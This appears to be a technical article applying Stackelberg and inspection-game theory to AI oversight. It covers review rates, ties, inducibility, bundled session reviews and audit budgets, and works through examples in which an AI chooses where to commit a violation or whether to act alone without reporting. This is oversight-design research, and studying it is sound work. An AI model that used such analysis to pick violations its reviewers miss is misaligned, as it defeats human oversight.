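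In the inspection game, the overseer randomised because the review rate changed the AI's incentives. Here the review rate doesn't affect them, and the overseer spreads its reviews only to insure itself against either choice the AI might make. Commitment also gains the overseer nothing, because its payoff can be anything from 2 to 4 even if the two players move simultaneously. In the Nash equilibria of that game, the AI can leave its mistakes in A with any probability from 1/2 to 1.

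No review policy can make an AI choose one behaviour over another if the AI is indifferent between them under every policy, even if the overseer strongly prefers one and knows the AI's payoffs exactly. For example, an AI might write code that is easy or hard for a person to follow. If every check the overseer can run returns the same result for both versions, and the AI cares only about the results, no schedule of those checks will make it write the readable one.

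Equivalence depends, however, on which actions the overseer has. Suppose the overseer gains a third option, a review of A that gives the AI one extra point if the mistakes are there and nothing otherwise. If it uses this option with a very small probability and reviews A in the ordinary way the rest of the time, the AI strictly prefers to leave its mistakes in A. The guaranteed value then rises to at least 4. As Leonardos and Melolidakis observe, giving the leader more actions can never lower L or H, but it can lower the leader's payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

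### The interval from L to H

The two failures enter the general formula for the guaranteed value in different ways. Let X(a) be the set of policies to which a is a best response, and let E(a) contain a and every action equivalent to it. Let D be the set of actions that some policy makes strictly better for the AI than everything outside E(a). An action that is inducible is in D, and so is one that would be inducible if its equivalents did not exist. Von Stengel and Zamir's two formulas, as Leonardos and Melolidakis restate them, are

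L = max over a in D of [ max over x in X(a) of ( min over k in E(a) of u_O(x, k) ) ],

H = max over all a of [ max over x in X(a) of u_O(x, a) ].

The formula for H restates the earlier search over the regions where each action is a best response. To compute L, the overseer ignores actions outside D, such as disclosing in the first game. For each action in D, it assumes the AI will pick whichever equivalent action is worst for the overseer, as with the mistakes in A or B.

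L equals the guaranteed value defined earlier. The overseer can get at least L, or as close to it as it likes, because by the mixing argument it can make the AI strictly prefer the actions in E(a) to all others. It can't guarantee more than L, because against every policy the AI's best responses include some action in D and all of that action's equivalents. Actions outside D are best responses only on sets of policies too thin to fill any part of the policy space by themselves.

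Von Stengel and Zamir prove that the overseer's payoffs in subgame-perfect equilibrium form exactly the interval from L to H. If an equilibrium gave the overseer less than L, the overseer could switch to a policy that guarantees more.

The overseer can also get any value v between L and H in equilibrium. At the policy that yields H under favourable ties, the tied response that is worst for the overseer gives it at most L, by the definition of L. The AI can therefore mix the worst and best tied responses so that the overseer gets exactly v. If the AI settles ties against the overseer at every other policy, the overseer would get at most L by switching, so it has no reason to switch. For example, the disclosure game has an equilibrium in which the overseer reviews everything, the AI discloses half the time and the overseer gets 7.

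In the inspection game, L and H are equal, so subgame perfection was enough to make the AI comply at the tie. If L is lower than H, subgame perfection doesn't determine what the AI does at the tie, and it doesn't favour any payoff in the interval over another.

Leonardos and Melolidakis argue that L should be treated as the value of the game to the leader, and they call it the *commitment value*. They trace the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who introduced the value of a zero-sum game by imagining that one player chooses a randomised strategy first and the other responds to it. The overseer's lowest Nash equilibrium payoff never exceeds L, and its highest never exceeds H. However, its highest Nash payoff can exceed L, as it does in the game with two parts. Leonardos and Melolidakis leave open the question of which games prevent this.

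L equals H if every action of the AI is either inducible or never a best response. In that case, D contains every action that is ever a best response, each E(a) contains only a, and the two formulas coincide. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the overseer may not want the actions that violate it, or may be indifferent between equivalent actions.

It is also weaker than the usual assumption that a game is *non-degenerate*, meaning that no policy has more pure best responses than the number of actions it mixes. Leonardos and Melolidakis give an example in which the leader has three actions and the follower two:

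| | AI: Left | AI: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer: Top** | −3, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Overseer: Middle** | 1, 1 | −3, 2 |
| **Overseer: Bottom** | 0, 3 | 3, −1 |

The AI has two best responses to the single action Top, so the game is degenerate. If the overseer commits to Top, it gets 2 or −3, depending on how the AI settles the tie. But both of the AI's actions are inducible. If the overseer plays Middle instead of Top one time in a hundred, Right becomes the AI's only best response and the overseer gets 1.95. L and H are both 2, while the overseer gets 3/7 in the game's only Nash equilibrium.

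Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that if the leader's best commitment in a non-degenerate game is pure, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's response. The overseer in such a game must therefore randomise to do better than in all its Nash equilibria, and its best randomised policy normally leaves the AI indifferent. The small adjustment is thus needed in the games where commitment helps most. Bulinski and colleagues prove that for almost all payoffs, an optimal randomised policy leaves the AI a tied response that would hurt the overseer.

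### The argument from random payoffs

Defenders of the optimistic convention reply that games with a gap between L and H are extremely rare. If someone drew all the payoffs at random from a continuous range, the probability of a gap would be zero.

If the AI's payoff from action a rises by a constant c whatever the overseer does, and all other payoffs stay the same, then the AI's advantage from a over every other action rises by c, and so does the margin t. For any values of the other payoffs, only one value of c makes the margin zero, and a continuous random draw has probability zero of equalling that value. So with probability one, no action has a margin of zero, and L equals H.

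Bulinski and colleagues attribute the result to von Stengel and Zamir. They first state it for a *dense* set of games, meaning that every game has one with L = H arbitrarily close to it. "Almost all" requires the stronger property that the set has full measure. They add that it does, though they could find no reference that states this explicitly. Gan and colleagues use the same reasoning to treat a positive inducibility gap as a mild assumption. Randomly generated games almost never have a gap of exactly zero, and an action with a negative margin can be deleted because the AI will never choose it.

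Simulations support this. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) compared the leader's payoff under favourable ties with its payoff from robust solutions, which are built to withstand unfavourable ties. The follower's payoffs lay between −1 and 1. With a safety margin of up to 0.001, the robust solutions lost no measurable payoff on average over 100 runs. At 0.01 they kept 97% or 98% of the payoff, and at 0.1 between 61% and 79%. The leader could almost always induce the actions it wanted, except in a few runs at the largest margin. But payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range rarely tie exactly, so these results are weak evidence about games in which somebody chose the payoffs.

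The argument also shows only that L and H almost always agree, not that they agree on the value the overseer prefers. In the disclosure game, adding 0.01 to the AI's payoff for disclosing makes both L and H 9.01. Subtracting 0.01 instead makes concealment strictly better for the AI at every review rate, so both are 5. An overseer facing the exact tie can't infer from the rarity of ties that it will get about 9, because half of the nearby games give it 5. A random disturbance removes the ambiguity but may leave the overseer with 5.

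Leonardos and Melolidakis concede that the difficulty concerns only degenerate games but add that "ignoring degeneracy is not a satisfactory answer". The strength of the argument from random payoffs depends on where a game's payoffs come from. Payoffs that reflect many small, independently varying gains and losses would be exactly equal only by coincidence, but a scoring rule with a few possible values can make them equal.

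### Equalities that designers create

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose an overseer wants an uncertain model to say "I don't know", the model cares only about its expected score, and the overseer's policy is to choose at random among graders that score this way. Saying "I don't know" scores 0 with every grader and a guess scores at least 0, so no mixture of these graders can make "I don't know" the model's only best response. The two replies tie if none of the graders would ever accept the guess, and otherwise guessing is strictly better.

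Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few specialised tests for hallucination won't be enough, and that the main benchmarks need different scoring. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the overseer adds a grader that takes away a point for a wrong answer, and uses it with probability w. A model whose guess is right with probability q then expects (1 − w)q + w(2q − 1) from guessing, which is negative only if w is greater than q/(1 − q). For a guess with a 20% chance of being right, the overseer has to use the new grader more than a quarter of the time, and for one with a 40% chance, more than two-thirds. The new grader therefore makes admitting uncertainty inducible, but only if the overseer uses it often.

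Pass marks can have the same effect. Bulinski and colleagues study *satisfaction games*, in which the follower cares only about whether its payoff reaches a threshold. An earlier paper had conjectured that introducing such a threshold never lowers the leader's payoff under favourable ties. Bulinski and colleagues refute this with a family of two-by-two games, including the one below. In each cell, the AI's original payoff is second and its payoff after the threshold is third.

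| | AI: Left | AI: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer: Top** | 0, 1, 1 | 4, 0, 0 |
| **Overseer: Bottom** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |

With the original payoffs, the AI strictly prefers Right if the overseer plays Top slightly less than half the time, and L and H are both 3. The threshold counts any payoff of at least 1 as a pass, which removes the extra point that gave the AI a reason to choose Right against Bottom. Left now always passes and Right passes only against Bottom, so Left weakly dominates Right. H falls to 2, which the overseer gets by always playing Bottom if the AI breaks the tie in the overseer's favour, and L falls to 1.

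Ties are also common in the rewards that developers use to train language models. *IRPM* (2026) found that a model scoring answers against a rubric gave two different answers exactly the same score 8.2% of the time, averaged over several benchmarks. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), where a language model judged the answers of small models in training, between 26% and 64% of pairs of answers received identical rewards. Both extremes came from the same trained model, judge and subject (science), with 26.3% of pairs tied when the judge made its evaluations independently and 63.6% when it made them in a batch.

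These figures overstate how often an AI would be indifferent in the theory's sense. Two answers can get the same score on one occasion and still have different expected scores. In *IRPM*, averaging eight scores for each answer cut the rate of ties from 8.2% to 0.47%, which suggests that most of them came from rounding and chance. Equivalence also requires equal payoffs under every policy, but these experiments compared scores under one scoring procedure at a time. Ties from a fixed test are harder to dismiss, because two programs that pass every test the overseer could run will get the same score however many times they are scored.

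An AI may also care about something other than its score. A tie in the reward then doesn't make it indifferent, but the reward gives it no reason to choose the answer the overseer wants. Ties can also keep training from influencing the choice. In a common method called GRPO, a model produces a group of answers to the same question and learns from the differences between their rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that if each reward is either 0 or 1 and each of the G answers in a group succeeds independently with probability p, all of them get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers per group and a 90% success rate, this happens in about 43% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups about which answer is better.

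Developers can add a finer score to break such ties, but it has to be higher for the right answer. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks answers first by hard rules and then by a judge's score, from 0 to 100, for how well they satisfy broader principles. The hard rules left 41–42% of pairs tied. Among those pairs, the finer score was higher for the answer labelled better in the benchmark only 58–59% of the time. An AI that responded to this score would strictly prefer one answer in nearly all of these pairs, and in many of them it would prefer the wrong one.

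## What if the overseer cannot adjust its review rates one at a time?

A reviewer who reads the transcript of an AI's whole working session checks everything the AI did in it. The overseer can have more or fewer sessions read, but it can't review one action in a session more often than another. Air marshals face the same restriction, since a marshal on a series of connecting flights can't guard the first and third and skip the second. Researchers who study security games call such a fixed bundle a *schedule*.

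The general theory already covers schedules, because the overseer can mix any of its pure actions, and here each pure action is a choice of bundle. The usual defence of favourable ties in security games is looser. It is that a defender can slightly lower the coverage of one target, and no other, to make that target the attacker's only best response. Guo and colleagues show that schedules can make this impossible, and that the defender may then have no policy that secures the strong Stackelberg equilibrium payoff.

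### Four tasks and one reviewer

Their main example has one guard and four targets. *Inducible Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018), a shorter version of the work, lists the example's payoffs. In terms of oversight, an AI works on four tasks and will commit a violation in exactly one of them. The overseer has one reviewer, who can read one of four records. Record A shows tasks 1 and 2, record B shows task 3, record C shows task 4, and record D shows tasks 2, 3 and 4.

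| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's payoff if the reviewer misses the violation** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **AI's payoff if the reviewer sees it** | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| **Overseer's payoff if the reviewer misses it** | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −2 |
| **Overseer's payoff if the reviewer sees it** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A task's *coverage* is the probability that the reviewer reads a record that shows the task. If a task's coverage is c, a violation gives the AI 1 − 3c in task 2 and 2 − 6c in any other task.

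The overseer would like the violation to fall on task 2, where it does the least harm, but task 2 is a best response at only one policy. The AI likes task 2 at least as much as task 1 only if the probability of reading record A exceeds that of reading record D by at least 1/3. It likes task 2 at least as much as tasks 3 and 4 only if the probability of reading A is at most 1/3. The overseer must therefore read A, B and C with probability 1/3 each and never read D. Every task then has coverage 1/3 and gives the AI 0. This is the strong equilibrium, in which the overseer gets −1/3 if the AI breaks the four-way tie by choosing task 2.

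The next table compares this policy with two close neighbours and with a very different one.

| Policy | Coverage of tasks 1, 2, 3, 4 | AI's choice | Overseer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, 1/3 each | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Any task | Between −1/3 and −4/3 |
| A 32%, B and C 34% each | 0.32, 0.32, 0.34, 0.34 | Task 1 | −0.68 |
| A 34%, B and C 33% each | 0.34, 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | Task 3 or 4 | −1.34 |
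| A 49%, D 51% | 0.49, 1, 0.51, 0.51 | Task 1 | −0.51 |

To make the AI strictly prefer task 2, the overseer would have to cover that task less, which it can do only by reading record A less often. That cuts the coverage of task 1 by the same amount, and the AI has twice as much at stake in task 1, so it switches to that task. Reading A more often takes time from B or C, so the AI switches to task 3 or 4. With neighbouring policies, the overseer can secure at best a payoff approaching −2/3, which is twice its loss in the strong equilibrium.

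The dominance test from the general theory confirms that task 2 is not inducible. Suppose the AI chooses task 1 with probability 2/3 and tasks 3 and 4 with probability 1/6 each. This mixture gives the AI the same payoff as task 2 if the reviewer reads A (−2), B (1) or C (1). If the reviewer reads D, the mixture gives 0 and task 2 gives −2.

The overseer does better by giving up on task 2. If it reads A and D half the time each, tasks 1, 3 and 4 tie, and a slight shift towards D makes task 1 the only best response. The overseer's payoff then approaches −1/2, which is the guaranteed value of the game. The overseer cannot reach this policy by making a small correction to the strong equilibrium, because it would have to start reading record D, which it never reads in that equilibrium, and stop reading B and C.

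Relying on the strong equilibrium payoff can also lead the overseer to choose a worse way of reviewing. Suppose the reviewer could check any one of the four tasks at a time. The strong equilibrium then covers task 2 with probability 1/5 and each of the others with probability 4/15, for a payoff of −0.4. The overseer can secure this payoff because the small adjustment works here. The four records have a better strong equilibrium payoff, −1/3, but the overseer can secure only −1/2 with them, so single-task reviews are the better choice. Guo and colleagues raise the same concern about security agencies, which may use such forecasts to decide how many guards to hire or patrol boats to buy.

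### A solution that doesn't rely on favourable ties

Guo and colleagues score a policy by what the overseer can secure in its immediate neighbourhood. They call this the policy's *utility guarantee*. In the notation used so far,

G(x) = lim sup as x′ → x of [ min over a in BR(x′) of u_O(x′, a) ].

The inner minimum resolves ties against the overseer, as in the formula for L. The limit superior is then the highest value that policies can approach as they converge to x. In the example, G is −2/3 at the strong equilibrium and −1/2 at the even mixture of A and D. The highest value of G over all policies equals the guaranteed value L.

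An *inducible Stackelberg equilibrium* is a policy that maximises G, together with a rule for the AI's response. Some of the AI's actions may be equivalent, so the rule first chooses a group of equivalent actions and then an action within it, though many groups have only one member. If several groups tie, the AI considers only those that some policy makes strictly better for it than everything else, and picks the one that is best for the overseer. Within that group, it picks the action that is worst for the overseer. Assuming a favourable choice between groups is harmless, since the overseer can bring about that choice by changing its policy slightly. The rule assumes the worst within a group because no change of policy would help there.

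This equilibrium exists in every finite game, while a weak Stackelberg equilibrium may not. For each group that the overseer can induce, the policies to which that group is a best response form a closed and bounded region, and the overseer's worst payoff within the group varies continuously over that region. This payoff therefore reaches a maximum there, and with finitely many groups, one of these maxima is the largest. G measures the payoff the overseer can approach, so it avoids the sudden drop at a tie that can leave a game without a weak equilibrium. However, the overseer has to play a policy slightly different from the equilibrium one, such as 49% and 51% in the example, and accept slightly less than −1/2.

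Computing the equilibrium takes little more than computing a strong one. If no two targets are equivalent, the procedure is:

1. Test each target with the linear program for inducibility, and keep it if its margin is positive.
2. Delete all other targets from the game and from every schedule.
3. Compute a strong Stackelberg equilibrium of the reduced game with any existing algorithm.

In the example, the first step removes task 2. Record A then shows only task 1 and record D only tasks 3 and 4. In the strong equilibrium of the reduced game, the overseer mixes evenly between A and D, and the violation is in task 1. Deleting a target is safe because, at any policy where that target is a best response, it ties with some group that the overseer can induce.

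Guo and colleagues also prove that the whole computation reduces in polynomial time to computing strong equilibria of games with the same schedules. An overseer that can solve its game under favourable ties can therefore also solve it without assuming them. In the paper's timing tests, with up to 400 targets and five guards, the two computations took almost the same time.

### If the reviewer can skip part of a record

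The difficulty disappears if every part of a schedule is also a schedule. Korzhyk and colleagues introduced this condition, which holds for a patrol that may bypass any stop on its route. It also holds trivially if each schedule has only one target, as in their model of the checkpoints at Los Angeles airport. Under this condition, Guo and colleagues prove that every strong equilibrium is also inducible, provided the target that the attacker chooses has some coverage. The defender can drop that target from a small share of the patrols that would have visited it. This lowers its coverage without changing that of the other targets, so the attacker strictly prefers it. If the target has no coverage to remove, a gap like the one in the disclosure game can return.

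In the example, the overseer can get a higher payoff by skipping some reviews. Suppose the overseer reads A and D half the time each, but the reviewer ignores task 2 in 35% of cases. Task 2 then has coverage 0.65 and gives the AI −0.95, while every other task gives it −1. The AI chooses task 2, and the overseer's payoff is −0.175. As the share of skipped reviews falls towards one third, the overseer's payoff approaches −1/6, compared with −1/2 when the same reviewer reads the same records without skipping any.

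An AI overseer could arrange this by having software cut pre-selected actions out of a transcript before a reviewer sees it. The software must actually remove them, because reviewers who read everything and only promise to overlook some actions may still punish a violation they find there. An AI that expects this will treat those actions as covered by review. Cutting is limited, however, because a reviewer may need the whole session to judge any one step.

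Guo and colleagues show that the loss has no bound in games without the condition. They construct games with n schedules in which the strong equilibrium's policy guarantees the defender only 1/(n − 1), while an even mixture of two schedules guarantees 1/2. With 101 schedules, the equilibrium policy guarantees 0.01 and the mixture guarantees 0.5.

### How often does the strong equilibrium mislead?

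Guo and colleagues tested this on randomly generated games. In games with 100 targets and one guard, 15% to 30% of targets were inducible, and the share rose with the number of schedules and their length. This share alone is weak evidence of the size of the problem, because most targets that the defender can't induce may be ones that the attacker never wants, and a strong equilibrium also excludes those.

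A strong equilibrium is *overoptimistic* if it predicts a higher payoff for the overseer than its policy guarantees, and *suboptimal* if another policy guarantees more. The researchers report how often each occurred in ten settings, with 50 games per setting. The games had 400 to 800 targets, three or five guards, and 18 to 30 schedules of 24 to 42 targets. In nine of the ten settings, the strong equilibrium was overoptimistic in 18% to 38% of games and suboptimal in 4% to 14%. So in most of the games where it was overoptimistic, no other policy guaranteed more.

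The tenth setting has 18% overoptimistic cases and 26% suboptimal ones. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the definitions make every suboptimal case overoptimistic too. A suboptimal policy guarantees less than L, and H, the strong equilibrium value, is never below L, so the policy also guarantees less than H.

How the researchers drew the payoffs matters more. Rewards were whole numbers from 0 to 5 and penalties whole numbers from −5 to 0, so only 36 combinations were possible for the attacker. There were at least 400 targets, so many of them had identical stakes. The argument from random payoffs also holds for schedules, so payoffs drawn from a continuous range would almost never have produced a gap between H and L. The percentages therefore describe games whose stakes fall into a few grades, such as when an overseer rates the severity of violations from 0 to 5.

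Guo and colleagues reply that equal payoffs only make their examples easier to present, and they offer an example in which no two tasks have the same payoffs. One record covers tasks 1, 2 and 3, and another covers task 4. A missed violation in tasks 1 to 4 gives the AI 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and a detected one gives −1, −2, −3 and −8. The defender gains 100 from stopping a violation in task 2 and far less from stopping one elsewhere. In the strong equilibrium, the defender reads each record half the time and gets 50 if the AI chooses to violate in task 2. Policies close to this one guarantee the defender only 0. The most that any policy can guarantee is about 8.8, with the AI violating in task 4.

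This example still depends on the coincidence that violations in the first three tasks all become worthless to the AI at a review rate of exactly one half. If the penalty in task 2 were −1.9 instead of −2, the overseer could induce a violation there and secure about 52.6. If it were −2.1, the AI would never choose task 2, and both H and L would be about 8.8. An overseer whose estimate of the penalty could be off by 0.1 in either direction can't tell which of the three games it is in, so it can count on only about 8.8.

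### Budgets

A limited budget also links review rates, because time spent reviewing one task can't be spent on the others. Unlike a schedule, though, a budget still allows the small adjustment. To make the AI strictly prefer one task, the overseer only has to review that task slightly less, and it can leave the saved time unused. The adjustment fails only if the task already gets no review.

Liu and Shen, in *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, rely on this when they assume favourable ties. Their auditor has one budget for quick investigations, which may turn up clues, and another for full audits. It announces its policy, and an attacker then picks one of many targets. The assumption is reasonable in their model because each target has its own audit probability, but it would need a separate justification if one audit covered several targets. To keep the problem tractable,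 Liu and Shen let the audit of a target depend only on the clue found there. They prove that the auditor should then always audit a target that shows a clue, and that it can find its best policy by solving a series of convex programs. It also need not investigate the target it expects the attacker to choose. Investigations help at other targets, where finding no clue lets the auditor save a full audit. In simulations with 50 targets, adding an investigation budget of 0.1 to an audit budget of 5 noticeably raised the auditor's payoff when investigations were accurate and used little budget.

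*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) makes the opposite assumption, that whenever several equilibria are possible, the agents settle on the one that is worst for the auditor. In its model, a large number of agents each claim a benefit, some of them falsely. In the paper's two-type example, half the agents qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and an agent who falsely claims the higher payment loses 4 if audited. At an audit rate of exactly 1/4, the lower type is indifferent between honesty and lying, and the auditor gets 1/4 in the worst case. Just above that rate everyone is honest, and the auditor's payoff approaches 15/8. No policy attains 15/8, so no optimal policy exists, but the paper gives a fast algorithm that comes as close as the auditor likes. It also proves that the worst and best cases have the same value if penalties grow no faster,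 in proportion, than payments.

When the number of audits is fixed, agents can dilute them by making the same claim, because the audits then reach a smaller share of those agents. In the two-type example, 100 agents can all claim the higher payment in equilibrium unless the auditor can carry out more than 25 audits. Above that threshold, Das and colleagues show that the auditor can secure its best-case payoff exactly by making its audit rates depend on how many agents make each claim. If these totals match the pattern it wants, it audits at the planned rates. If too many agents claim the top payment, it uses all its audits on them. In all other cases it audits nobody, which gives agents a reason to return to the top claim. No other pattern is then stable. This works only on a crowd in which no single agent can shift the totals, so it doesn't help an overseer watching one AI.

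Finding the best use of an audit budget can be hard. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study a firm that scores applicants on several features and can audit each at its own rate. Auditing deters an applicant from faking a feature if the expected penalty is at least what the applicant would gain by faking instead of improving. In their example, honest improvement costs an applicant 0.6, faking income costs 0.3, faking assets costs 0.2, and an applicant caught faking loses 2. The firm has to audit both features, income at a rate of 0.15 and assets at 0.2, because an applicant deterred from faking one would fake the other. When applicants have different, overlapping sets of features they can fake and the firm has a hard cap on inspections, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard, so no known method solves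 every large case quickly. The problem is tractable if the firm instead pays for each inspection and has no cap.

An overseer can also make better use of limited review capacity by auditing more when it sees suspicious signals. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) considers companies that run AI models for others and put up a deposit, which they forfeit if an audit catches them cheating. In one worked example, letting the audit rate rise with suspicious signals cut the baseline rate needed for honesty from 37% to 14.5%. With the same deposit, no constant rate was enough.

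Leaving part of a budget unused can even be optimal. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott) analyses a defender whose assets disappear once an attack on them succeeds. An attacker who expects to profit from the same asset later may prefer to strike it while it is protected, because it will then survive. Extra protection makes such an asset a more attractive target, and in the paper's three-asset example the best policy leaves that asset unprotected and part of the budget unspent.

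Ties also matter when there are several overseers with separate budgets. In *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023), each defender commits to its own patrols and the attacker goes to the target with the least total coverage. When targets tie, the attacker might choose the one that hurts a defender who has just changed its policy, or the one that suits that defender, and this choice strongly affects which equilibria exist.

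### Deterring violations and steering them

In security games, the attacker always attacks something, but an AI can also comply. Suppose the AI in the four-task example gets 0 if it commits no violation. If the overseer reads records A and D half the time each, a violation gives the AI −2 in task 2 and −1 in any other task, so complying is its only best response. A reviewer who could check only one task at a time would need coverage above 1/3 on all four tasks, which is more than one reviewer can provide. Reading whole sessions helps an overseer that wants to deter every violation, because each review covers more tasks.

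Bundles are a problem for an overseer that can't deter every violation and hopes to steer the AI towards the least harmful one. Choosing which sessions to read may not influence which violation the AI picks within a session. If two actions appear in exactly the same sessions and bring the AI the same gain and the same penalty, the AI is indifferent between them, and the overseer has to plan for the more harmful one. Designers can create this tie by accident if they set one fixed penalty for any violation in a session. A penalty that grows with the harm breaks the tie, since the AI then strictly prefers the less harmful violation whenever there is some chance of a review.

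## Which outcomes can be forced when overseer and AI move in turn?

A penalty that grows with the harm is a simple example of a policy that responds to what the AI has done. In much oversight, the AI takes a step, the overseer sees it and responds, and the AI takes the next step. Game theorists represent this as a *game tree*, or extensive-form game. The game starts at the root. At each branching point, called a node, one player chooses a branch, and every path leads to an end point that gives both players' payoffs. The overseer's policy covers all of the overseer's nodes, including those the game may never reach, and can randomise at each one. The AI learns the policy and responds with a plan, which is a choice of branch at each of the AI's nodes.

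In the following example, an AI is considering a change to some software. It can report the change to the overseer or act alone, and the overseer sees which it chose before responding.

| AI's move | Overseer's response | Overseer's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Approves | 4 | 2 |
| Reports | Rechecks | 6 | 1 |
| Acts alone | Rolls the change back | 0 | 1 |
| Acts alone | Leaves the change in place | −5 | 4 |

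The overseer does best when the AI reports a change and the overseer rechecks it. If the overseer commits to rechecking every report and rolling back every unreported change, the AI gets 1 whether it reports or acts alone. The overseer then gets 6 if the AI reports and 0 if it acts alone. As in the inspection game, a small adjustment removes this risk. If the overseer approves one report in a hundred without a recheck, the AI's expected payoff from reporting rises to 1.01, so it strictly prefers to report, and the overseer gets 5.98. So H and the guaranteed value L are both 6, although no policy attains L.

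### Promises and threats the overseer would rather not keep

Without commitment, each player does what is best for it on its turn. The overseer rechecks a reported change, because 6 is better than 4, and rolls back an unreported one, because 0 is better than −5. The AI again gets 1 whether or not it reports the change, but the overseer can't break the tie by promising to approve a few reports, because the AI knows that once a report arrives, the overseer will do better to recheck it.

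The overseer loses more from being unable to commit if a rollback leaves the AI with 1.5 instead of 1, perhaps because the AI keeps some benefit from the change. Without commitment, the AI would get 1 from a recheck and 1.5 from a rollback, so it acts alone and the overseer gets 0. With commitment, the overseer can approve half of all reports and recheck the rest. The AI then expects 1.5 from reporting, the same as from acting alone, and if it breaks the tie by reporting, the overseer gets 5. Approving slightly more than half of the reports secures nearly 5 without relying on how the AI breaks a tie.

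*Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games* (Ling, Kolter and Fang, 2022) gives an even smaller example. The AI can leave, which gives both players 0, or stay and let the overseer choose between two outcomes. The first gives the overseer 10 and the AI −1, and the second gives the overseer −1 and the AI 1. An uncommitted overseer would choose the first, so the AI leaves. If the overseer commits to choosing each outcome half the time, the AI is indifferent between staying and leaving, and the overseer gets 4.5 on average if the AI stays.

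Commitment can also make a threat credible. Suppose a rollback again leaves the AI with 1 but damages the system, so that the overseer gets −6 from rolling a change back and −5 from leaving it in place. Once the AI has made the change, the overseer would rather leave it in place. An AI that foresees this acts alone and gets 4, and the overseer gets −5. If the overseer instead commits to rolling back every unreported change and approves a small share of reports, the AI reports and the overseer gets nearly 6.

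This threat doesn't reduce the overseer's payoff, because the AI never gives the overseer a reason to carry it out. In the inspection game, the overseer had to decide whether to review without knowing what the AI had done, so maintaining its threat reduced its payoff each time it reviewed honest work. In a game tree, it can reserve the punishment for an AI that has misbehaved.

An overseer that meets the same AI repeatedly can also use later rounds as rewards and punishments. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the overseer gains nothing by committing. In two rounds without commitment, both players defect each time and the overseer gets 2 in total.

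Now suppose the overseer commits to defecting in the first round. In the second, it will cooperate with probability 1/4 if the AI cooperated in the first, and defect otherwise. The AI defects in the second round either way. If it cooperates in the first, it gets 0 and then an expected 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2. If it defects in the first, it gets 1 and then 1, which is also 2. An AI that settles this tie by cooperating gives the overseer 5 + 3/4 = 5.75. A slightly higher probability of cooperation in the second round would break the tie and give the overseer almost as much. The overseer has to commit to this reward in advance, because it would do better to defect once the second round comes. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024), in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, use the same principle in longer games, putting the rounds that are worst for the follower first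 and "treats" at the end so that the follower always has a reason to continue.

### Testing which end points the overseer can reach

The strength of a threat depends on where the AI would be when the overseer carried it out. The *punishment value* of a node v, written M(v), is the lowest payoff to which the overseer can hold the AI from v onwards. It follows from working backwards through the tree:

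- At an end point, M(v) is the AI's payoff.
- At an overseer node, M(v) is the lowest punishment value among the nodes to which the overseer can move.
- At an AI node, M(v) is the highest punishment value among the nodes to which the AI can move.

In the original example, the punishment value is 1 both after a report, where the overseer would recheck, and after the AI acts alone, where the overseer would roll the change back. The overseer's own payoffs don't affect these values. Ling and colleagues call the policy that achieves them the "grim strategy".

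Chen, Deng and Li (2022), in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, use punishment values to test which end points are feasible when the overseer commits to a pure policy. Their test covers games without chance events in which both players see every move. An end point z is feasible if and only if

u_A(z) ≥ M(v) at every AI node v on the path from the root to z.

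The condition is necessary because an AI at v can secure at least M(v) whatever the overseer has committed to, so it would leave any path that gave it less. The condition is also sufficient because the overseer can commit to following the path to z as long as the AI does, and to punishing the AI as hard as possible after any departure. The AI then gets at most M(v) by departing at v, so following the path is a best response.

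This test allows the AI to settle ties in favour of z. A short derivation gives a strict version that doesn't depend on ties. Let w be any node to which the AI could move by leaving the path. Some pure policy makes every best response lead to z if and only if

u_A(z) > M(w) for every such w.

If the condition holds, the overseer can use the same policy of following the path and punishing departures. The AI does strictly worse if it leaves the path at any point, so all its best responses end at z. If the condition fails at some w, the AI can move there and get at least as much as z would give it, whatever the policy. At least one of its best responses therefore ends somewhere other than z.

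The strict version compares z with the branches the AI could take instead, because replacing "≥" with ">" in the original test would make it too strict. If an AI chooses between two end points that give it 3 and 1, the punishment value of its node is 3. The end point worth 3 would then fail the test because it doesn't exceed that value, even though the AI will certainly choose it.

Applied to the original example, the two tests give different answers for half of the end points.

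| End point | AI's payoff | Punishment value of the AI's other branch | Feasible | Secure against any tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report, approve | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Report, recheck | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Act alone, roll back | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Act alone, leave in place | 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

With a pure policy, the overseer can get 6 if a tie breaks in its favour, but it can guarantee only 4. If a rollback leaves the AI with 1.5, rechecking fails both tests, because it gives the AI a payoff of 1, which is below the punishment value of acting alone.

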